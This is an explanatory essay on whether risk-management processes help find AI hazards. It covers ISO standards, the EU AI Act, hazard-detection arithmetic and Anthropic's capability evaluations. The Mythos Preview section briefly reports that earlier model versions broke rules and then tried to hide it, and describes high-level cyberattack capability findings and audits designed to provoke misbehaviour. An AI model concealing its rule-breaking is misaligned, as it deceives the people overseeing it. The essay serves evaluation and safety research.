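# Is a risk-management process necessary for finding and correcting AI hazards?

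## What is a risk-management process, and what does it not show about an AI model?

Risk management is the organised work of finding out what could go wrong, judging how likely and how bad it would be, and doing something about it. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have followed written risk standards for decades, and AI developers now have their own. Critics object that a developer can carry out every required step, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model, because the audit mainly examines the company's procedures and looks only briefly at what the model does. A common reply is that this is true but procedures are still necessary, because a developer with no records of its tests, changes and accidents will miss dangers it could have found and learn little from the ones it runs into. This reply, which we call the necessity claim, is much weaker than a claim that procedures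 make a model safe, but it could still be wrong.

### Hazard, risk and control

A hazard is a potential source of harm. For an AI model, it is usually an ability, such as writing working attack software, or a tendency, such as inventing drug doses. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A control is anything that lowers the likelihood or the severity, like an output filter, a human reviewer, or a limit on who may use the system. Controls often leave the hazard itself unchanged. A chatbot that tends to invent doses still has that tendency when a filter blocks them, so the full risk returns if someone turns the filter off.

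*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two meanings of "risk" used in standards. In ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect may be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for writers of safety standards, ties risk to the probability and severity of harm to people. A company can apply the ISO 31000 definition honestly and still spend most of its effort on lawsuits and lost customers, because the definition refers to the company's own objectives. Here, "risk" has the Guide 51 meaning.

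### The cycle, step by step

ISO 31000 arranges risk management as a cycle, which Ziosi and colleagues divide into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Suppose, for example, that a firm wants to put a chatbot on a pharmacy's website to answer customers' questions about medicines.

In planning, the firm writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it, and whether the system includes only the model or also the drug database it consults and the pharmacist who takes over hard questions. It also decides how much risk it will accept. For example, it might allow at most one answer in 1,000 to contain a dose that could injure someone. This limit is a risk criterion, and the firm should set it before seeing any results so that the results don't influence it.

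Identification produces a list of what could go wrong, the controls already in place, and the consequences if those controls fail. For example, the model might confuse two drugs with similar names. A parent might ask about a child and get the adult dose. Someone might ask how much of a painkiller is fatal, which is outside the intended use but easy to foresee.

Analysis estimates how large each risk is. Pharmacists write 2,000 test questions and grade the chatbot's answers. Six answers, or three in 1,000, contain a harmful dose. Evaluation then compares this rate with the criterion. The rate is three times the limit, so the firm cannot release the chatbot as it stands.

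Mitigation means reducing the risk until it is acceptable. The firm stops the chatbot from giving any dose for a child, passes those questions to a pharmacist and repeats the test. This time it finds one harmful answer in 2,000 and releases the chatbot. ISO 31000's word for this stage is "treatment", which also covers passing the risk to someone else, such as an insurer, or accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues prefer "mitigation" because passing on or accepting a risk doesn't make harm less likely or less severe.

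Three activities run alongside all the stages: recording and reporting, monitoring and review, and communication with the people concerned. The firm records its questions, grades and reasons, and monitors the chatbot in use. It goes back to an earlier stage when the model changes or a customer complains, so the process continues after launch.

Even this simple example leaves a lot to the firm's judgment. The observed rate of one harmful answer in 2,000 is half the permitted rate, but with so few events, the true rate could be as high as about 2.4 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, more than twice what the firm said it would accept. To show that it meets its criterion, the firm would need roughly 3,000 test questions with no harmful answers, and even that would count only if the questions resembled the ones customers ask. A firm can complete the risk-management cycle without calculating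 a confidence interval, though Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that AI standards can require one with every safety-relevant measurement.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the Estonian standards body, places it in the same family as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Its requirements cover leadership, staff competence, AI risk assessment, monitoring, audits and corrective action, and an annex lists reference controls. Organisations of any size can use it, whether they develop AI, build it into products or only use it. A bank that bought a recruitment tool could therefore hold the same certificate as the laboratory that trained the tool's model.

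The certificate attests to the management system, which *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes in terms of policies, roles, objectives and continuous improvement. The paper distinguishes this from ISO/IEC 23894, which offers techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating AI risks in line with ISO 31000.

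Conformity means meeting the requirements of a standard. An organisation may declare its own conformity or have an auditor confirm it. An auditor of the pharmacy chatbot's maker would check whether a written risk criterion exists, who approved it, whether the firm carried out its planned tests and who followed up the six bad answers. A requirement on the chatbot itself might instead be that no more than one answer in 1,000, on a specified set of questions, contains a harmful dose. Meeting that requirement would be a safety property, a fact about how the system behaves under stated conditions. The two kinds of evidence can overlap, since an auditor who reads the test report learns something about the chatbot. But the auditor's task is to establish that the firm did the test and acted on the result, which the auditor can do without asking the chatbot any questions.

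Bisconti and Galisai point out that a general standard cannot regulate an AI model's behaviour by setting one performance threshold for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be intolerable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards set the process and the form of the evidence, and that sector-specific standards set the thresholds. This is sensible for a diagnostic tool, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions, since no single sector can set its limits.

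### How the EU AI Act uses process

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes much of this cycle a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Article 9 of the Act requires a documented risk-management system throughout the product's life. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, this includes identifying risks, estimating those from foreseeable misuse, reducing risks and testing the result. Article 17 requires a quality management system. The Act also sets requirements for the product itself, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

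Its wording is general, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. These are European standards that the European Commission requests, reviews and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity" with the matching part of the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity. So if a standard lets dangerous systems through, their providers are still presumed to comply until an authority shows otherwise.

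The Commission did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. According to its FAQ, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. In 2024, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had made a broader criticism in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which faulted existing international work for tending to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. The JRC wanted standards that focus on the product and require testing against suitable metrics and thresholds. But it doubted that anyone could prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, so it asked instead for rules on how providers choose thresholds, which would require them to show that their choices are appropriate.

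Progress on the European standards has been slow. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and lists only one finished harmonised standard, with all the others still in development. That standard is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has clauses on validation, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release and serious incidents. Its introduction explains "quality" as compliance with the Act's requirements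 for providers, which is very different from the everyday sense of a product that works well. The standard on risk management itself, prEN 18228, was still a draft in July 2026, according to a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones duties that were due to begin in August 2026, and cites the late standards as one reason. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 9 therefore does not yet bind any provider of a high-risk system.

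General-purpose models, such as those behind today's chatbots and agents, come under a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025. According to the Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. Much of the code is also about process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment that requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and giving assurance on risk, to fund that work properly and to promote a healthy risk culture.

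### The objection

A competitor of the pharmacy chatbot's maker might also write down a risk criterion, but allow one harmful answer in 100. If it tests, records, reviews and corrects just as carefully, and its product stays within its own limit, the same auditor could pass both firms, though the competitor's customers may receive ten times as many harmful doses. A good auditor would press the competitor to justify its figure, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure that it must meet. An auditor could also pass two firms whose tests differ greatly in rigor. If one hires specialists to spend a month trying to make its model misbehave and the other runs a short, fixed set of questions, both will have a method, a result and a signature on file.

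The objection is hard to dismiss because it applies even when a firm follows its own procedures. Stricter auditing would catch a firm that skips them, but not one that faithfully follows weak procedures, because the standard leaves the strength of the procedures largely to the firm.

Risk management is also harder for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Ziosi and colleagues observe that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems, which are built for one task. When planning risk management for software that sorts job applications, a firm can state the intended use and list most of the ways the software might go wrong. A frontier model has no comparable short list of uses, and what it can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for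 anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. If a firm misses a danger at the identification stage, the later stages may never address it, even if they are carried out perfectly. The JRC likewise found in 2024 that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. ISO/IEC guidance on risks in generative AI was still under development in the Luxembourg list of July 2026.

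Developers' own safety frameworks only partly make up for this. In these documents, frontier AI companies name the dangers they test for and the capability levels at which they will add safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares them with international standards. It finds that the frameworks are specific about frontier models but often don't explain what counts as risk or how thresholds were chosen. The international standards are systematic and have long been used in high-stakes industries, but they are often abstract and change too slowly to keep up with the technology.

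### What the reply relies on

Defenders of risk-management processes can accept nearly all of this. Bisconti and Galisai, who set out in detail what AI standards should require, write that "none of these requirements solve AI safety in the abstract". In their view, the requirements let people compare systems, notice when one gets worse and hold providers to their claims.

The claim that a risk-management process is necessary rests on four practices. A documented evaluation is a planned test of a model, with a written record of its method, result and effect on a decision. Change control is a set of rules requiring staff to record, review and test every change before it reaches users, and to be able to reverse it afterwards. Traceability is the ability to follow a behaviour or decision back to the model version, data, settings and people that produced it. Incident reporting means telling those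 who need to know, inside or outside the company, when an AI system has caused harm. Many schemes also collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and some definitions of "incident" include them.

In return, defenders expect the process to let developers find hazards they would otherwise miss, establish who is responsible for a decision, and learn enough from one failure to prevent the next.

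## Why call process necessary if it cannot guarantee safety?

Software engineers debated this question long before anyone proposed certifying AI. In 2007 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science and engineering, published *Software for Dependable Systems*, a committee report on how to tell whether software can be trusted in aircraft, hospitals and other places where a failure can kill. The report gives little weight to process as proof that software is dependable but still requires it, so it is a good source for the strongest case that process is necessary.

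### A chain of evidence

The committee began with quality control in factories. A factory that makes identical bolts can measure a few to learn how good its process is, then infer the quality of the rest. This doesn't work for software, because developers rarely make the same program twice and evidence about one is little help in judging the next. The committee accepted that better process can lead to better software, but judged the link too weak to count as evidence that a given program is dependable. AI developers are in much the same position, since each new model differs from the last even when they use similar procedures to make both.

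Despite this, some certification schemes prescribed more burdensome procedures for more critical software and implied that a developer who followed the strictest ones could expect less than one failure in a billion hours of operation. The committee wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis".

It asked instead for a "dependability case" that states explicitly what the software will do, in what environment and how reliably, with evidence that an outsider can check. This is close to what AI developers now call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

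Building such a case takes process, because a test result is only useful if people know which system it describes. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's maker tries 3,000 questions and gets no harmful dose. The answers depend on the model version, the standing instructions, the drug database and the filter settings. If an engineer changes the filter the next morning without recording it, the firm has no record that its test result is for an older version. In a similar example from the committee, a developer has to show that the software in use is the software it tested, so its build procedure should record which version of each component went into the product. The National Research Council concluded that rigorous process is essential for preserving this chain of evidence but is "not per se evidence of dependability".

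The committee also argued that without a rigorous process, developers' claims about their own product aren't credible, presumably because a customer can't tell whether they ran one test or reported the best of twenty. Such developers are also unlikely to find and correct flaws in the way they work. The committee quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who thought that the real value of tests was to expose inadequacies in the methods and skills of the people who write the code. For example, a team that patches a fault without fixing the vague specification that caused it may well produce similar faults.

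Rushby, a member of the committee, summarized this in the slides *Software For Dependable Systems* (2008) by calling process and testing "necessary but not sufficient". The slides also list things the committee did not know, such as how much of some industries' good safety records comes from caution, experience and culture instead of certification.

Some of the committee's reasons are stronger than others. Almost as a matter of logic, a test result is worthless if nobody can say what the developer tested. But the claim that a developer without a rigorous process will fail to correct its own bad habits needs evidence, and the committee complained repeatedly that there was hardly any data on which development methods work. It also thought an elaborate process could be worse than none, because excessive documentation distracts developers from more important work and hardly anyone reads it.

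### Rules that nobody can write in advance

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue for process from the regulator's side. A rule has to generalise, so one that fixes a design or a test score needs a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for reasons the regulator understands. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for this. AI tools differ in structure, training and data, people put the same model to very different uses, and the harms range from car crashes to discriminatory hiring. The firm also tends to know more about its product than the regulator does. If a regulator bans race as a variable, for instance, a model can still pick up racial patterns from postcodes, and the ban may keep the developer from noticing.

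Coglianese and Crum recommend management-based regulation, in which the law requires a firm to look for the risks itself. The firm must write down what its system is for and how it might fail, adopt procedures against those failures, monitor the results and keep the plan up to date. Regulators or outside auditors can inspect all of this. Coglianese and Crum compare this approach to a leash, which protects passers-by only while someone is holding it.

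One case Coglianese and Crum discuss is the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision but failed to classify her correctly, and the human driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. They make clear that this is a guess, but it illustrates how process adds another person who might notice a gap.

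Coglianese and Crum cite lower risks under similar rules for toxic chemicals and food, but concede that positive results are "never guaranteed". Firms can just "go through the motions" when they produce the required plans. Regulators therefore have to oversee how firms monitor their own systems, and auditors need information about how the firm trained the model and how it operates. Coglianese and Crum also accept fixed rules in some cases. An AI-assisted car brake can face the same performance test as any other brake, and a law could require chatbots to answer requests about self-harm with details of a crisis line.

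Coglianese and Crum's argument supports putting management duties into law, because regulators of general-purpose AI can specify little else. Firms under such duties may still fail to find their hazards. A regulator who knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to recognise a bad plan, and audits only partly solve this problem. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, draws on Coglianese and Crum and stresses their condition that delegating risk management to firms requires capable regulators and continuing scrutiny.

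### Help that depends on someone acting

Ziosi and colleagues make a more modest case, accepting that documentation does not reduce risk directly and that incident reporting does not prevent hazards beforehand. In their account, monitoring is mainly for detecting problems and passing them on to someone who can deal with them. At the pharmacy, the record of harmful answers protected customers only because it led the firm to send children's questions to a pharmacist.

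Ziosi and colleagues think documentation matters because other people need it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model, or an auditor who reviews it, has to know what the developer tested and where the model is known to fail. Incident reports can limit further harm and expose weaknesses in existing controls. But these benefits depend on people acting on the information. An alert from a monitoring system, for example, helps only if it leads in time to a human review, a restriction on access or a return to an earlier version. Although Ziosi and colleagues favour documentation, they list how to design it so that it observably reduces risk, instead of merely increasing transparency, as an open problem.

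### What "necessary" can mean

All these authors want developers to have a process, but they don't all need the word "necessary" to mean the same thing.

People sometimes find hazards without a process. A single user can stumble on a dangerous answer, and outsiders have found many hazards in released models. The claim that process is necessary is therefore false if it literally means that nobody ever finds a hazard without one. None of these papers takes that view, though a warning that dangerous capabilities will go unfound can easily imply it.

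A weaker claim is that process raises the chance of finding a hazard. Most of what Coglianese and Crum, and Ziosi and colleagues, write about detection requires only this claim. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) supports it by comparison with other industries. Analysts of nuclear plants and aircraft work forwards from an initial fault to its possible consequences, and backwards from an accident to its possible causes, which lets them map many routes to harm. Campos and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety policies for lacking a similarly systematic search. The comparison makes the claim plausible but doesn't show how large the benefit would be for AI. If process raised the chance of discovery by only one percentage point, it would be hard to call it necessary.

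The National Research Council's central claim is that without process, nobody can justify saying that software is safe. A model might be safe even if its developer kept no records, but nobody would have good grounds for saying so.

This claim is the hardest to refute. Suppose an outside laboratory thoroughly tests a released model without the developer's help and finds it safe for some use. The laboratory can justify its conclusion without the developer's process, but only by following a process of its own. It also needs to know that customers will use the same model it tested, which it may have to learn from the developer. Mathematical proof seems a better counterexample, because a valid proof that a program never takes some forbidden action holds no matter how disorganized the work behind it was. Even then, someone must show that the proved program is the one in use. The National Research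 Council wanted extensive testing as well, because proofs rest on assumptions about the computer and its surroundings that may be false.

However, the claim about justification implies very little about harm. Nobody is injured if a firm releases a safe model without keeping records. Even a firm with perfect records may learn from them only that it has no grounds for calling its model safe, and it could still release the model.

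### What "process" can mean

"Process" is also ambiguous. It can mean the work of trying to make the model misbehave, arguing about the results and changing the product. It can also mean the records of that work, or conformity to a named standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. A developer can have any of these without the others.

Records stop reflecting the actual risk-management work when people write them to confirm a decision they have already made. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, describes it as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the safety argument. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases worsen developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout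 development. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since both want developers to gather evidence and neither wants a document written at the end to justify a release.

Organisations often don't check whether their documented controls match what happens in practice. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risks. Few of them made this check systematically, and few disclosed their full methods. Reporting is voluntary, so organisations that didn't report may do worse.

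A team can even follow a process without thinking about the risks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past technological disasters to AI, argues that people in computing often treat checklists as decisive performance standards, when checklists are better suited to drawing out risks and communicating them. For example, the question "Could a child use this?" helps only if the team thinks about it before ticking the box.

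The National Research Council did not base its case on any particular standard. It left experts free to choose their own process and methods, except for a few basics. It said customers should not regard a developer as a source of dependable software if the developer fails to control versions of its code or track defects systematically. But the Council suspected that much of the benefit of DO-178B, the standard for airborne software, came from the safety culture that its strict requirements encourage. If so, a standard can help by changing how people work, even if compliance proves little about the product.

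The strongest version of the necessity claim is therefore that developers need to carry out risk management to find hazards, and need to keep records of it so that other people can rely on what they found. A certificate supports this claim only to the extent that it reliably indicates that the developer does the work and keeps the records.

### How much process adds

A hypothetical example shows how a process can raise the chance of finding hazards without being strictly necessary. Suppose a model has 100 hazards and the developer's process finds 60. Outsiders, such as academics, customers and security researchers, find half of whatever the developer misses, so they find another 20, for a total of 80. If the developer had no process and found nothing itself, outsiders would find 50. The process therefore raises the share of hazards found from 50% to 80%, which is a large gain, but half would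 be found without it.

The gain is only 30 points because outsiders would have found 30 of the developer's 60 hazards anyway. The process may still help with those 30, since outsiders often find a hazard only after release, when it may already have hurt someone.

This calculation assumes that the hazards the developer missed are no harder for outsiders to find than the rest. They will often be harder, because insiders and outsiders share assumptions. In an example from Campos and colleagues, a developer may assume that a model can help with a biological weapon only through knowledge from its training, and test that knowledge. But a model that can take in very long texts can also use material that a user supplies. Outsiders who rely on the developer's question set will miss this too. Partly for this reason, Campos and colleagues want both staff and third parties to do open-ended red-teaming,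 in which testers attack the model without a fixed list of risks.

Suppose that outsiders working alone still find 50 hazards, and that we vary only how many of those the developer missed.

| Outsiders' finds among the developer's 40 misses | Total found with process | Total found without process | Gain from process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
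| 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

In the bottom row, the developer's and outsiders' blind spots overlap as much as possible. Outsiders find no hazards that the developer missed, and the process adds only the ten hazards that outsiders would not have found.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule for software. Write *a* for the chance that one method misses a given fault and *b* for the chance that another method misses it. Both vary from fault to fault. Then:

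share that both miss = (average *a* × average *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive when both methods tend to miss the same faults, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. In the example, the developer misses 0.4 of the hazards and outsiders miss 0.5, so with zero covariance 0.2 of the hazards escape both. A covariance of 0.1 raises this to 0.3 and cuts the gain from process from 30 percentage points to 20.

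Littlewood and colleagues applied the rule to an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students checked the code and 36 tested how the programs ran. In the first program, a checker found 59% of the faults on average and a tester 53%. The researchers calculated that one of each would together find 80%, which is very close to the invented figures. Two checkers working separately would find only 76.5%, because checkers tended to miss the same faults. If their misses were independent, they would find 83%. In the second program, the methods complemented each other better. For example, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the checkers missed. A checker and a tester together would find 82% of the faults in that program.

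The students' faults were in conventional code, so the percentages don't apply to AI models, but the mathematics does. It implies that an outside auditor who only repeats the developer's own tests will add less than the auditor's success rate suggests. It also suggests that a developer's process should add most in places outsiders can't reach, such as the training data and unreleased versions.

No developer could measure the 60% in the example, because nobody knows how many hazards a real model has. The experimenters knew how many faults there were because they had planted them. A simple count also treats all hazards as equal. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a method that is very good at finding small faults may do little for reliability. Similarly, a developer that finds 60 minor hazards but misses the one that helps someone build a weapon has done badly.

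The example also overstates the benefit of a process by assuming that a developer without one would find nothing. Engineers who use their own model every day will notice some of its hazards. If they found 40 of the 100 by working informally, outsiders would find half of the other 60, for a total of 70. If a formal process helped the developer find 60 instead of 40, the total would be 80. Of the 30 additional hazards that the example credited to process, 20 would then be found because capable people looked at the model at all, and 10 because they looked systematically.

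## Do documented evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities?

Documented evaluations have revealed dangerous abilities in AI models, and at least twice the results changed how a company released a model. Both cases come from Anthropic, a US AI company that publishes an account of its tests, called a system card, with each major model, so most of what outsiders know about the two decisions comes from the company itself. Evaluations are much less good at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

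### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation starts by defining a threat. One threat in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 was that the model might significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a biological or other weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic measured this help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. A model that only saves experts some time poses a different threat, which needs different tests.

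Testers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they create tasks that represent parts of the work. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Other tests gave the model long virology assignments to complete by itself, or compared its answers to 33 sensitive questions with experts' answers.

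The testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation. Claude refuses many dangerous requests, so Anthropic also tested versions without the training that makes it refuse. It gave them search and biology tools, let them reason at length, and rewrote the instructions after studying failed attempts. It tested versions from several points in training and reported the highest scores to the people making the decision.

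A developer should choose its thresholds before it sees the scores. For the planning trial, Anthropic's threat analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at plans 2.8 times as good as the control group's, and significant additional risk at plans five times as good. On the virology assignments, a score below 0.5 would count as evidence that the model lacked the ability, and a score above 0.8 would count as evidence that the model had it. Scores in between called for more evaluation.

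Finally, someone has to use the result to make a decision. At Anthropic, one team wrote up the findings and another criticised them. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's safety policy then decided which safeguards the model needed.

### Claude Opus 4: too close to rule out

Anthropic tested Opus 4 alongside a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
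|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of plans, relative to control group | 2.8 acceptable, 5 significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First virology assignment | below 0.5 lacks ability, above 0.8 has it | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second virology assignment | same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one virology assignment but was far below the threshold on the knowledge questions. In the planning trial, the control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio, about 2.5, is below the 2.8 threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical errors, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the dangerous ability. This seems right for such a small trial, because the margin of error on each average was 13 percentage points, and if the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have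 been about 2.9.

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, without concluding that the model had crossed the capability threshold for them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that company policy requires the stricter safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. The safeguards included software that monitors conversations and blocks a narrow class of weapons-related material, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

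Sonnet 4 came out at the same time under the ordinary safeguards, which suggests that the tests influenced the decision. But Anthropic had thought since its previous model that it might soon need the stricter level, and decided on it in the lead-up to the release. It might have applied the stricter safeguards to its next leading model even if the scores had been somewhat lower.

Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company's policy did not publicly define that level, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do so by then. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had made the promise outdated. The system card outlines the higher threat as substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, but describes this work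 as preliminary. Outsiders can't easily check a claim that a model falls below an unpublished threshold.

### Why someone has to look

Ordinary use would probably not have revealed what the planning trial did. Few customers spend two days planning a biological attack, and the model refuses most of those who ask about one, which hides its ability to help without removing it.

Developers can't work out a model's abilities from what they trained it to do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

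Some abilities also show up only after many attempts. Mythos Preview found a way to crash computers that run OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, through a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand, which together cost almost $20,000. One or two runs would probably have found nothing so serious.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a decision without a threshold

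Anthropic's older cybersecurity tests had become too easy to measure the abilities of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved all 35 challenges in a standard set on each of ten attempts. A perfect score shows only a minimum level of ability, so the company tested the model on real software.

In one test, Mythos Preview had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with five attempts from each of 50 starting points. Carlini and colleagues report that it produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successful attacks used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test.

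The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the model's skill at building attacks was one of the main reasons for this restriction.

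But Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its safety policy did not require the restriction. The tests changed the decision anyway, so the case is good evidence for testing but weaker evidence for formally tying scores to decisions. With Opus 4 too, the company used its judgment to go beyond what the 2.8 line alone would have required. Another company could use the same freedom to release a model that narrowly fails.

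Anthropic might also have noticed the ability without a formal evaluation. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. Staff who use the model all day are unlikely to miss an ability this large. Formal testing probably contributed more by measuring the jump from Opus 4.6 than by revealing the ability, and that measurement gave the company a reason to hold back a valuable product. However, staff would be unlikely to discover by accident how much a model helps a novice plan a biological attack.

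The restriction gave defenders more time. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### What a clean result is worth

So far the tests found something. When they find nothing, a simple calculation shows how much reassurance they provide. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

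(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, which is why the pharmacy in the earlier example needed about 3,000 clean answers to meet its limit. If people use a model ten million times a day, a 0.1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but 3,000 trials aren't enough to show that. To lower the bound to ten failures a day, the testers would need three million clean trials.

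Anthropic put Mythos Preview through 2,300 automated audit sessions, in which another AI model simulated a situation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. If a behaviour never appeared in these sessions, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.13%. But the sessions came from only about 1,150 scenarios, and two sessions with the same scenario may have similar results. In the worst case, the sessions would count as about 1,150 independent trials, and the bound would double to 0.26%.

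Some of the behaviours that worried Anthropic most were far rarer than this. In internal testing, earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, 2,300 ordinary sessions would have about a 2% chance of including a case. An audit can improve the odds by setting up situations where misbehaviour is more likely, but the failure rate it measures then no longer estimates the rate in normal use.

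The bound is reliable only if the tests also resemble real use. Suppose that 90% of a model's uses are short chats, in which it never fails, and 10% are long sessions in which it operates a computer and fails 2% of the time. It fails in 0.2% of uses overall, or 20,000 times a day at ten million daily uses. A team that tests only short chats will never see a failure, and after 3,000 trials it will calculate a bound of 0.1%, half the true rate.

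In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest weighting test results by how often each kind of request occurs, as a partial remedy. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%). After weighting by how common such requests are in a collection of real conversations, the researchers estimated that the model would fail to refuse about one self-harm request and seven hateful requests per 100,000 queries. Weighting helps only with kinds of request that testers already know about and can count.

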